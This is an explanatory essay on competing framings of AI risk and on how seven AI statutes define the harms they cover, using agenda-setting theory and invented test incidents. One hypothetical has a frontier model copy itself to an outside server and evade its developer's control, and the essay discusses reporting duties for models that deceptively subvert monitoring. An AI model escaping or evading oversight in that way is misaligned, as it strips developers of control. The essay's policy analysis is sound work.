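# How competing definitions of AI risk decide which harms legislation addresses

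## Two ways of defining AI risk, and how theories of agenda-setting explain lawmaking

Artificial intelligence (AI) law consists of the rules that legislatures and regulators write for software that predicts, decides, or generates text, images and code. Legislators have to write these rules for particular dangers rather than for "AI risk" in general. Examples include hiring tools that discriminate, fabricated sexual images of real people (deepfakes), chatbots that harm children, and models that could help someone kill many people. Each choice of which danger to address rests on a problem definition, which is an account of what is wrong, who or what causes it, and who should fix it. Legislative time is short, so these definitions compete. Political scientists have studied that competition since the middle of the twentieth century under the name agenda-setting, in fields as different as air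 transport and sexual harassment.

Two framings have dominated the argument over AI. Framing an issue means emphasizing some of its aspects and neglecting others. People who hold the present-harm framing want policy to deal first with harms that are already occurring, such as discrimination, deepfakes, privacy loss and harm to chatbot users. Those who hold the catastrophic-risk framing want policy to first prevent rare, very large harms, such as mass-casualty weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control over AI systems.

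### What each framing counts, blames and proposes

Researchers usually call the two camps "AI ethics" and "AI safety". *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of where research on race falls between them, defines ethics as work on harms to people and groups, including discrimination, privacy loss and unaccountable decisions. It defines safety as work on securing highly capable systems against misalignment (a system pursuing goals its makers did not intend), misuse and catastrophe. The study therefore classifies a paper on racial bias in a language model as ethics unless the paper treats the bias mainly as a safety problem, and it acknowledges that its finding that "race research is classified as ethics" follows partly from these definitions. Its definition of safety comes from the safety frameworks of companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. The *International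 AI Safety Report* uses a broader definition that also includes malfunctions and systemic risks.

The camps also differ over blame. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares a founding text from each. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies present harms, blames unequal power. It argues that market demand and hype steer technology, and that marginalised communities are harmed as a result. DAIR wants those communities to be paid to help design systems and to be free to refuse harmful ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns of human extinction, blames AI laboratories that pursue goal-directed systems smarter than people without taking the danger seriously. It wants an international "off switch", a capacity to halt development. One text per camp is a small sample, and both texts come from the more outspoken members of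 their camps.

The two diagnoses lead legislators to regulate different people. A legislator who starts from present harm will tend to regulate whoever uses a system on others, such as an employer or a landlord, through anti-discrimination duties, notices and rights of appeal. One who starts from catastrophe will focus on the few developers able to build the most capable models, and will want testing and security before release. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, followed the second approach when it used a threshold of 10^26 computing operations to trigger regulation. Oldenburg and Papyshev object that this threshold equates scale with danger.

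The two camps disagree more about evidence than about values. People injured by a tool already in use can file complaints, and auditors can test the tool. Those who fear a future catastrophe have to rely on capability tests, forecasts and arguments about how one could happen. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. The AI researchers Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree on what current technology can do. They disagree about how fast capabilities will advance and whether there would be a second chance after a failure, and legislators can't settle those questions by holding a hearing on an existing product.

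The present-harm side includes scholars of fairness and accountability, along with civil-rights, privacy and labour groups. The catastrophic-risk side includes technical safety researchers, staff of frontier laboratories, and the effective altruism movement. Oldenburg and Papyshev note that predictions of AI disaster have helped direct the movement's funding. Money contributes to the divide, but *Measuring the Machine* (2026) calls it simplistic to attribute the divide solely to financial interest and competition.

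AI ethics and AI safety researchers mostly ignore each other's work. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) assembled 3,555 papers, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from safety laboratories and authors. They classed 95.4% as disengaged from the other field. Only 32 papers set out to discredit it and 59 built a substantive bridge, which fits separate agendas better than open hostility. A language model scored the papers, and the researchers' own coding of a subset agreed with it only moderately until they revisited the disputed cases. The 95.4% figure also needs careful interpretation, since a paper on backdoor attacks has no particular reason to discuss facial recognition.

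### Framings outside the pair

Dividing definitions of AI risk into present harms and catastrophic risks leaves some out. Harm to children is a present harm, but child-safety advocates blame a narrow class of products, speak for victims whom nobody blames, and ask for age checks and parental controls, whereas civil-rights groups ask for bias audits. National security overlaps with catastrophic risk on weapons and cyberattacks, but an official who defines the danger as a rival state's lead in AI may want faster development at home, the opposite of what MIRI wants. People who put innovation first see regulation itself as the danger. In his 2023 manifesto, the third text in Oldenburg and Papyshev's comparison, the investor Marc Andreessen casts regulators as obstacles to growth that he says would eventually benefit everyone.

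Optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about AI conflict less often on jobs than on existential risk. Koçak and colleagues paired such conclusions and asked whether one speaker could hold both. They found that 82.0% of the pairs were incompatible on existential risk, 36.9% on employment, and 25.7% on human relationships. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs, but they disagree about whether the gains will be concentrated in few hands and whether displacement will correct itself without policy. On companion chatbots, the disagreement is about values. Eugenia Kuyda, founder of the companion app Replika, cites measured falls in loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman does not contest them, but he doubts that comfort from an artificial partner counts as the relevant benefit. These speakers are podcast guests, not legislators, but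 a lawmaker drafting a companion-chatbot bill faces the same question and has to answer it through the definitions in the bill.

The two main views are compatible, and many people hold both. A person can believe that a screening tool discriminates today and that a later model may help someone make a weapon. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev, the UK's AI Security Institute works on loss of control as well as misuse, bias and societal resilience. The framings compete over which risks come first, how lawmakers spend their time and how duties are worded.

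### Attention, bills and duties

A framing can succeed by winning attention, an introduced bill or an enacted duty. Attention is the coverage, speeches and hearings that a danger receives. An introduced bill is a proposal, and in most legislatures a single member can file one with little effort, sometimes only to send a signal. An enacted duty is a provision in force that requires or forbids a named kind of actor to do something. Passing one takes a majority, usually in two chambers, and often an executive's signature.

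Public attention, proposed bills and binding legal duties can easily diverge. A warning of extinction can fill the newspapers for a month while a legislature passes a deepfake statute that few people notice. A hundred bills on algorithmic bias may yield one law, and that law may only set up a study group, without binding any developer or employer. Counting bills to show what legislators fear therefore measures only what they propose. Party control, lobbying money and a state's administrative capacity can also influence the result most at the step from proposal to binding duty, whatever the definition of risk.

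### How a definition might reach the statute book

Oldenburg and Papyshev find ideas in government policy resembling those in the three texts they study, but do not establish whether the ideas got there through lobbying, the media or some other channel. Theories of agenda-setting describe possible routes.

The oldest of these theories concerns which conflicts politics takes up. Schattschneider (1957), in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, and more fully in *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960), argued that a society has far more potential conflicts than its politics can hold, so defining the alternatives is "the supreme instrument of power". Intense conflicts displace weaker ones, so a bigger, unrelated conflict that draws away a cause's audience threatens it more than its opponents do. The scope of a conflict also matters, because the losers in a private dispute have reason to bring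 in the public and the winners have reason to keep it out. On this view, a hiring-bias bill may fail because legislators have turned to rivalry with China, even if nobody disputes the bias. AI companies would also be expected to prefer voluntary commitments to open legislative fights. The displacement explanation would be wrong if legislatures that take up frontier models kept passing discrimination laws at the same rate as before.

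Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, in *Two Faces of Power* (1962), added that a group can exercise power by sustaining values and procedures that keep an issue out of the public domain, so that conflict over it never starts. Their *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963) distinguished this from deciding not to act, as when a governor vetoes a bill. In a nondecision, aggrieved people never press their demand. In one small American town, for example, school administrators kept quiet because rural values prevailed and the town settled everything by unanimous vote. Bill counts miss such cases, and they also miss cases where a sponsor trims a proposal in advance to avoid a fight.

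A possible example in AI is the abuse of crowdworkers, a harm listed in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's catalogue of ethics research. To call its absence from a legislature's agenda a nondecision, an investigator would have to find the aggrieved workers and the rule or custom that keeps their complaint off the agenda. If a bill on the subject reached a vote and lost, that would be an ordinary defeat. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) objects that Bachrach and Baratz failed to distinguish covert control from the general bias of a system. In AI law, a lobbyist getting a bill quietly dropped would be covert control, while a legislature having no committee suited to hear it would be systemic bias.

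In "Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas", an article in Political Science Quarterly (1989), Deborah Stone examined how people assign blame for policy problems. The textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* lists Stone's four types of story. In an accidental story nobody is at fault, and in an intentional one somebody knowingly did harm. In an inadvertent story a deliberate act had unforeseen effects, and in a mechanical one a machine or routine carried out someone's purpose. Reformers try to show that a problem is not an accident, and those whom reform would burden try to show that it is. A deepfake has a maker with a motive, so it fits an intentional story, whereas advocates usually attribute a biased hiring tool to carelessness. Stone's argument suggests that lawmakers will adopt criminal penalties for the makers of deepfakes early, and will impose duties on whomever the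 winning story blames. Statutes that burden parties nobody had accused would be evidence against it.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains when issues lead to laws. In his account, recognised problems, worked-out proposals and political conditions develop as three largely separate streams. When they meet, a policy window opens for a short time, and policy entrepreneurs, people who work to join a problem to a favoured solution, try to get a law passed. A sudden and visible incident, called a focusing event, can open the window by drawing attention to a problem. Knaggård's *Framing the Problem* (2013) argues that scholars have neglected the problem stream, and that somebody must frame a problem before an entrepreneur can attach a solution to it. If Kingdon is right, an AI scandal should produce attention but little law when no draft bill is ready. A steady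 flow of statutes unconnected to incidents, elections or ready drafts would be evidence against his theory.

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones linked a policy's image to its venue, the institution with authority to decide it. A favourable image lets a small circle of insiders run a policy quietly for years. Critics who change the image can move the issue to a friendlier institution, a tactic called venue shopping. A related tactic, subsystem shopping, is to attach an issue to whichever existing policy area has the most favourable politics. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* restates the theory as one in which the same institutions produce many small changes and occasional large ones. If the theory holds for AI, laws should come in bursts, with image and venue shifting together, and a chatbot harm handled by a consumer-protection agency should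 get a different remedy from one before a technology committee. A sharp change in law after an election, with image and venue unchanged, would count against the theory.

Paul Sabatier's 1988 article *An Advocacy Coalition Framework of Policy Change* covers periods of a decade or more. It studies the policy subsystem, the settled set of actors, institutions and ideas in one policy area, where people from different organisations form coalitions around shared beliefs. Weible and Nohrstedt (2012) describe three layers of belief: deep values, core beliefs about the policy area, and narrow secondary beliefs. They also describe a "devil shift", a tendency to see opponents as more powerful and malicious than they are. If the framework holds for AI, we should see coalitions bargain over computing thresholds and reporting deadlines but refuse to give way on which harm comes first. If companies change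 sides whenever their commercial position changes, that would suggest that interest rather than belief holds a coalition together. AI law may still be too new to test the framework fairly.

*Problem Definition, Agenda Access, and Policy Choice* (Rochefort and Cobb, 1993) traced how the definition of a problem affects programme design and enactment as well as the agenda. Their edited book, *The politics of problem definition* (Rochefort and Cobb, 1994), broke a definition into parts that advocates can contest, including the problem's cause, its severity, how many people it affects, how close it is to the audience, who suffers, and whether an affordable solution exists. Catastrophic risk scores high on severity, while present harms score higher on the number of people affected and closeness to the audience. Child safety scores well on almost every part, which suggests that laws on it would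 pass most easily and echo the advocates' terms.

That expectation is easy to confirm by mistake, because a definition inferred from the finished statute will always seem to explain it. A fair test identifies the rival definitions before the vote, then compares legislatures with similar party control, lobbying and administrative capacity but different definitions. If the duties are the same anyway, the definition did not determine them.

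## How a definition of risk becomes the scope of a law

Comparing duties across legislatures requires knowing each law's statutory scope, meaning the systems, actors and harms that its definitions bring under its duties. Drafters build that scope from the parts of a problem definition. They turn the account of what is wrong into a type of harm, sometimes with a minimum size. They turn the account of the cause into a class of AI system and a route by which the system does damage, and the view of who should fix the problem into a list of people with duties. They then add exclusions, often for reasons that have little to do with the original problem, such as an agreement to leave banks to their existing regulators.

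### Six tests that a harm has to pass

A harm falls within a statute only if it passes every test in the statute's definitions. In logical notation, where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not":

Covered = System ∧ Actor ∧ Type ∧ Size ∧ Route ∧ ¬Excluded

If a harm fails even one test in a law's definition of risk, the law does not cover it. Anyone who wants to widen the law to include that harm therefore has to find every test it fails. Lowering a computing threshold, for example, would not make a statute about weapons cover discrimination.

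The system test determines which technology a law covers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to foundation models, which are general-purpose models trained on broad data, but only if their training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including any later fine-tuning. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) sets no computing threshold. It applies to any AI system that makes an important decision about a person or is a "substantial factor" in one, which can include quite simple software.

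The actor test determines who has duties. SB 53 places them on the company that trained the model. A firm that uses a small amount of computing to retrain someone else's frontier model and remove its safeguards appears to fall outside the law, because a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, the threshold amount of computing. Colorado divides responsibility between developers, who build or substantially modify a system, and deployers, such as employers, who use it. The U.S. Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), on intimate images, puts duties on people who publish the images and on platforms, but not on the company whose software produced them.

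A definition also limits the types of harm a law covers. Colorado's statute centres on "algorithmic discrimination", which means unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of their age, race, disability or another protected characteristic. The word "unlawful" ties the definition to existing civil-rights law, so it would not cover a tool that rejected applicants for an arbitrary but legal reason, such as the file format of their CV. SB 53 counts deaths, serious injuries, and damage to or loss of property, but explicitly excludes a fall in the value of shares from property loss.

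SB 53 also sets a minimum size for the harm. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. Colorado's law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act and California's law on companion chatbots have no minimum, so harm to one person is enough.

The route test concerns how the harm comes about. SB 53 covers three routes: expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; and the model's evasion of its developer's or user's control. Suppose a hacker directs a frontier model step by step through an attack on a hospital network, and 60 patients die. The harm is large enough to qualify, but on the plain wording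 it fails the route test because a person supervised the model and the attack used none of the listed weapons.

Exclusions can remove harms that meet all of a law's other criteria. Under SB 53, a developer need not count the risk from information that people could find in substantially similar form elsewhere, unless the other source is also a foundation model. Colorado's statute exempts a long list of technologies from its "high-risk" category, including calculators, spreadsheets and spam filters, unless they make or substantially influence an important decision. This list may reassure businesses, but it doesn't change the law's scope, because a system that does neither was never high-risk. The same statute's exemption for systems intended for "a narrow procedural task" does narrow the law, because it has no such condition.

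A statute can set a different coverage test for each duty. SB 53 uses "catastrophic risk" to define what developers must plan for and "critical safety incident" to define what they must report. The reporting duty sometimes applies to much smaller harms. For example, a developer must report a loss of control of a frontier model that causes bodily injury to even one person. The whistleblower provisions cover more systems, so a safety employee at a frontier developer can warn about a catastrophic risk from any of the company's foundation models, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

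### The seven laws compared

California's SB 53 was the first American statute on the safety of frontier models. It followed SB 1047, a stricter version that the governor vetoed, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Two other states then adopted SB 53's definitions. New York's governor signed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026. The original act covered only models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amendment dropped that condition and adopted California's thresholds. Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315. Davis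 Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says all three laws use "the same core regulatory template".

The EU AI Act of 2024 uses several tests to decide what it covers. Article 5 bans listed practices. Annex III lists uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, that make a system high-risk. During negotiations, EU lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Article 3 defines this as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact may come from a model's reach, or from its actual or foreseeable effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society.

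Under the Act's text, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 51*, a model acquires systemic-risk status if technical evaluation shows that it has high-impact capabilities or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes high-impact capabilities above 10^25 floating-point operations, according to the 2024 wording reprinted by the German data-protection firm DATUREX. The comparison below uses that 2024 text, which EU lawmakers amended in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus. It also uses Colorado's statute as the governor signed it in 2024, although legislators there have since taken up a bill to repeal and reenact its provisions.

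California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The definition excludes bots used only for customer service, video-game characters that can discuss only the game, and simple voice assistants.

| Law | System and actor | Harm, size and route | Main duties | Enforcement |
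|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations; fuller duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident, through one of three listed routes | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports; report incidents within 15 days | Attorney general; up to $1 million per violation |
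| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same thresholds; only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York; academic research at the state's accredited universities exempt | Same as SB 53 | Similar publication duties; report incidents within 72 hours; file a disclosure statement | Attorney general; up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | Same as SB 53 | As in New York, plus yearly independent audits; framework and audit duties start in 2028 | Attorney general; same maximums as New York |
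| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Any AI system used for a banned practice | Listed practices, such as social scoring and some harmful manipulation; no casualty or damage figure | Do not carry out the practice | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Annex III | Systems for listed uses; providers and deployers | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights; no casualty or damage figure | Risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
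| EU AI Act, systemic risk | General-purpose models, with a presumption above 10^25 operations; providers | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society; no casualty or damage figure | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, maintain cybersecurity | Commission; up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | AI that makes or substantially influences a "consequential decision"; developers and deployers | Algorithmic discrimination; no minimum | Reasonable care, impact assessments, notices, appeals | Attorney general only |
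| California SB 243 | Companion chatbots; platform operators | Suicide and self-harm content, sexual material for minors, bots that pass for human; no minimum | Crisis protocol, disclosure, break reminders for known minors | Injured people can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Intimate images, authentic or forged; publishers and platforms | Publication without consent; no minimum | Do not publish; platforms remove images within 48 hours of a valid request | Up to 2 years in prison where the victim is an adult, 3 where a minor; the Federal Trade Commission for platforms |

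Colorado defines a "consequential decision" as one that significantly affects whether, or on what terms, a person gets education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services.

The computing thresholds differ by a factor of ten. The EU Act presumes that a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities, while the three American frontier laws do not cover it. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the European threshold, a power that no official has in the three states.

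A developer's duties depend on its revenue as well as the computing used to train its models. A developer with $400 million in revenue and a model trained on 2 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer but not a large one. It has to publish a short transparency report and report critical safety incidents, but it doesn't need a safety framework. All three states limit civil penalties for missing these duties to large frontier developers, so the smaller company faces no such penalty if it fails to report.

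SB 243 suggests that a bill can keep its definition of harm while losing some of the duties attached to it. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier version would have banned reward systems that encourage addictive use and required regular independent audits. The enacted law still addresses chatbots and suicide but contains neither provision. Something other than the definition of the problem must explain why they were dropped. An industry coalition led by the trade association TechNet opposed the bill, but the analysis does not establish that this opposition was the cause.

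### Five invented incidents

The following five incidents are fictional. Each is assumed to happen within the territory of the law being applied, after all of that law's duties have taken effect.

| Law | Biased hiring tool | Chatbot worsens a teenager's crisis | Sexual deepfake | Attack with 60 deaths | Escape that hurts nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No | No | No | Yes | Planning duty; report only in some cases |
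| New York RAISE Act | No | No | No | Yes | Planning duty; report only in some cases |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | No | No | Yes | Planning duty; report only in some cases |
| EU AI Act | Yes, as a high-risk use | Disclosure; possibly the Article 5 ban | Labelling rules only | Yes, as a systemic risk | Yes, as a risk to manage |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Yes | Disclosure only | No | No | No |
| California SB 243 | No | Yes | No | No | No |
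| TAKE IT DOWN Act | No | No | Yes | No | No |

A retailer with 400 employees screens applicants with software that marks down people over 50. This meets each of Colorado's tests because the software substantially influences an employment decision and unlawfully disfavours people because of their age. The retailer and the software's developer both owe applicants reasonable care. The retailer must also tell applicants about the system beforehand, give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, let them correct wrong data and normally allow an appeal. If it discovers that the tool has discriminated, it has 90 days to notify the attorney general. A retailer with 30 employees would still owe applicants reasonable care and the notices, but if it met some further conditions it could avoid the impact assessment and risk-management programme that the larger retailer needs.

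The EU Act covers the same tool because Annex III includes recruitment. Its duties depend on how the tool is used, so they apply before anyone has shown bias. The three frontier laws do not apply, because the tool runs on a small model. If the developer rebuilt it on a frontier model, the incident would pass the system test in those laws but still fail the tests for type, size and route. Under the chatbot and deepfake laws, the incident fails the system test.

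Suppose a 15-year-old tells a companion chatbot about suicidal thoughts, the chatbot encourages them, and the teenager ends up in hospital. SB 243 forbids operators to let a chatbot engage with users of any age without maintaining a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content that includes referral to a crisis service. Other duties, such as a reminder every three hours to take a break, apply only if the operator knows that the user is a minor. The family can sue only over an injury that a violation caused, so their case would be much harder if the operator had an adequate protocol and the chatbot failed anyway.

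Colorado's law requires the operator to disclose that the user is talking to an AI system, unless that would be obvious. The EU Act has a similar transparency rule, which the overview in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* categorises separately from the high-risk duties. Article 5 of the Act bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, if they materially distort the person's behaviour and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Whether this ban applies would depend on how the chatbot worked. Under the frontier laws, one hospital admission is far below the size threshold for catastrophic risk, and the harm did not arise in any of the ways those laws list. The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not apply because the incident involves no intimate image.

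A man uses an app to make a realistic nude image of a former colleague and posts it on a social network. The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish such a "digital forgery" of an identifiable adult without consent, if the publisher intended harm or the publication caused it. He would not have committed this offence if he had made the image and kept it to himself. The offence also excludes images that show something the victim voluntarily exposed in public or a matter of public concern. A reasonable person must be unable to distinguish the image from an authentic one, so an obvious cartoon would not qualify. Once the victim sends a valid request, the platform has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies.

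The relevant rules in the 2024 text of the EU Act concern the labelling of artificial content. They would require the app's provider to mark its output, but they exempt personal, non-professional users from labelling and would give the woman little help. Colorado's law does not apply because nobody made a consequential decision about her, and SB 243 does not apply because the app is not a companion chatbot. The frontier laws do not cover harm of this type and size, whatever model the app used.

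In a hypothetical attack, a group uses expert-level help from a frontier model to release a chemical agent that kills 60 people. The model's developer has revenue above $500 million. The attack fits the harm described in the three state frontier laws because it involves a listed weapon and kills more than 50 people in a single incident. It would not fit if the model had given the group only information available in substantially similar form elsewhere. The developer must report the incident within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York or Illinois, but none of these laws makes it pay for the deaths. If it had published a proper framework, followed it and reported on time, it would owe no penalty under them, and the victims' families would have to rely on other laws.

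The EU Act covers the attack as a systemic risk, because a model above 10^25 operations is presumed to fall under its systemic-risk rules and the effects on public safety were foreseeable. Three of the laws do not cover the attack, despite the 60 deaths, because they concern decisions about individuals, companion chatbots and intimate images. The four laws that cover it represent only two designs, since three of them share a text.

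Suppose a frontier model copies itself to an outside server and runs there for two days beyond its developer's control, without hurting anyone or damaging anything. The frontier laws require a large developer's framework to address the risk that a model could evade control and cause a catastrophe, but they don't require developers to report every escape. In all three states, a loss of control is reportable if it causes death or bodily injury, and so is the theft of a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output. A harmless escape is reportable only if the model used deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. If the model escaped through a security gap without using deception, the developer probably wouldn't have to report it.

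While SB 53 was moving through the legislature, legislators limited some categories of critical safety incident to those that actually result in harm, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. An account of New York's law in the National Law Review, apparently based on the text before its amendment, lists the escape of model weights and critical failures of technical controls as reportable events. The EU Act's definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable effects, so a provider has to manage the danger of an escape in advance, but the Act defines a reportable "serious incident" by harm that has occurred. The Colorado, chatbot and deepfake laws do not apply to an escape itself.

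### Thirty thousand losses of $50,000

The words "single incident" can matter more than the $1 billion threshold beside them. Suppose a frontier model, running without meaningful human oversight, tricks 30,000 savers out of $50,000 each over a year. The total loss is $1.5 billion, which exceeds the threshold. The definition also covers theft by false pretences and intangible property, so the harm seems to qualify.

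A fraud campaign that causes $1.5 billion in total losses may still fall short of the statutes' threshold, because they require a single incident to cause more than $1 billion in losses and do not add up losses across incidents. If each fraud is a separate incident, the largest loss is only $50,000. The campaign would exceed the threshold if all the frauds were treated as one incident.

SB 53 does not define "single incident". Courts must construe the act liberally to serve its purposes, which favours treating a campaign by one model as one event. But the word "single" has to exclude something, most naturally an accumulation of separate losses. The legislature's findings also mention hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, which suggests that it had sudden disasters in mind. A year of frauds with different victims, dates and stories is not much like a sudden disaster.

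With small changes to the facts, the harm would clearly not be covered. If human criminals closely supervised the model, the harm would fail the route test however a court counted incidents. If the $1.5 billion were a fall in the value of the victims' shares, it would not count as a property loss. And if 30,000 people each suffered a serious injury in a separate incident, no incident would meet the threshold of more than 50 people.

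Other laws count harm differently. Under SB 243, 30,000 users each injured by one violation could claim at least $1,000 each, or at least $30 million in total. Colorado's statute applies to each discriminatory decision individually. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, with no minimum, and the definition of systemic risk includes harm that spreads at scale. A gradual loss across thousands of people could therefore count towards systemic risk in the EU, provided that it came from the capabilities of a sufficiently advanced model.

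### The case for thresholds and what they exclude

Numerical thresholds give developers legal certainty. A company can look up its revenue and estimate how much computing a training run will use before it starts, but it cannot know in advance exactly how dangerous a model will be. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions of frontier models and developers every year, and to consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Definitions without numbers leave more room for doubt. Before the governor signed SB 243, Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* warned that the bill's definition of a companion chatbot might include ordinary website assistants.

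Thresholds also spare small firms, an express aim of SB 53. The legislature found that the law should follow the most advanced systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It conceded that these companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that new legislation might then be necessary. Colorado's relief for deployers with fewer than 50 employees serves a similar purpose, but the justification is weaker because a small employer can discriminate as easily as a large one.

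The amount of computing used to train a model is only a proxy for what legislators care about. According to a recital to the EU Act, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, thresholds should be strong predictors of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk. Better algorithms can make computing a weaker predictor by producing the same capabilities with less of it, so the Commission has the power to amend the EU threshold. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes, so a dangerous model trained with slightly less than 10^26 operations would stay outside SB 53 until the legislature changed the threshold.

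The stronger objection is that the law leaves out diffuse harm. A computing threshold excludes small systems, but the law also requires a "single incident", more than 50 casualties and one of three listed routes. Together these requirements exclude most of the harm that frontier models could do to large numbers of people a little at a time. Fraud against many victims, worsening mental health and biased advice can all add up to more damage than one attack. If each incident stays small, the law does not cover these harms however many victims there are, and most of them also fall outside the three routes.

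Defenders of the frontier laws can reply that a catastrophe statute should deal with catastrophes. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 all state that their duties add to those under other laws, so they do not legalize harms outside their scope. The savers in the example could still rely on fraud law, and rejected job applicants on civil-rights law. This reply is convincing where another law exists and somebody can enforce it, but weaker where the harm is new or it is hard to identify who is responsible.

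It is also weaker where a narrow statute prevents other authorities from acting. SB 53 overrides local rules only if they specifically concern how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, which leaves cities free to address other harms. Illinois went further and made the regulation of frontier models an exclusive power of the state. Under that wording, Chicago apparently could not pass an ordinance about diffuse harms from frontier models, even though SB 315 does not address them. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB4705*, an introduced bill, covered large chatbot providers as well as frontier developers, so the narrower scope of SB 315 was a choice. Nobody can tell from the text of SB 315 alone whether beliefs about risk, lobbying or the cost of enforcement decided it.

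## Which harms enacted laws cover, as measured

Several organisations count AI laws by subject, and their counts show which definitions of risk have produced statutes. In US states in 2025, laws on deepfakes far outnumbered laws on any other harm, and in 2026 companion-chatbot laws spread fastest. Most of the AI provisions that Congress has enacted concern defence. Only three states regulate frontier models in general, and legislators have almost abandoned broad laws against algorithmic discrimination. Part of this pattern comes from how the laws are counted, because the trackers disagree about what an AI law is and use different categories.

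### 144 state laws in 2025

MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for clients, counted 1,208 AI-related bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 144 became law. For 2024, it counted 634 bills and 99 laws. The share that passed fell from about 16% to 12%. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* divides the 144 laws into four groups.

| Group | Laws | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the creation or distribution of deepfakes | 67 | Texas gives websites 72 hours to remove sexual deepfakes after a reasonable request |
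| Place mandates on private developers or deployers | 28 | California's SB 53 on frontier models |
| Contain no mandate | 27 | Mississippi's study task force |
| Place mandates on public bodies only | 22 | California police must disclose when AI helped write a report |

MultiState defines "AI-related" broadly enough to include driverless cars, facial recognition and budget items for AI education, according to its earlier analysis, *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025). A Connecticut law that allows the testing of autonomous vehicles is therefore one of the 144. The four groups also mix two ways of sorting, because one group is defined by a kind of harm, deepfakes, and the others by who has duties. The private-sector group includes a California law on services that help deepfake-pornography sites operate, so 67 probably understates the number of deepfake laws slightly.

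Of the 26 laws that placed mandates on private firms as of November 2025, MultiState classed 21 as narrow. These covered therapy chatbots, health insurers' coverage decisions, pricing algorithms and customer service at food-delivery companies, among other subjects. The five broad laws included SB 53 and a California rule that stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. None was a general discrimination statute like Colorado's. Virginia came closest to enacting one, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed the bill.

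Other trackers get different totals for the same year. Stanford University counted 150 laws, according to Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026), and New York University counted 159. These differences are small compared with the gap between the number of bills and the number of mandates. In the argument over state regulation, the White House adviser David Sacks cited 1,200 state bills as evidence that states were heading in different directions. In reply, the Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* (2026) pointed to the 26 laws that directly regulate AI companies.

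### Chatbots and data centres in 2026

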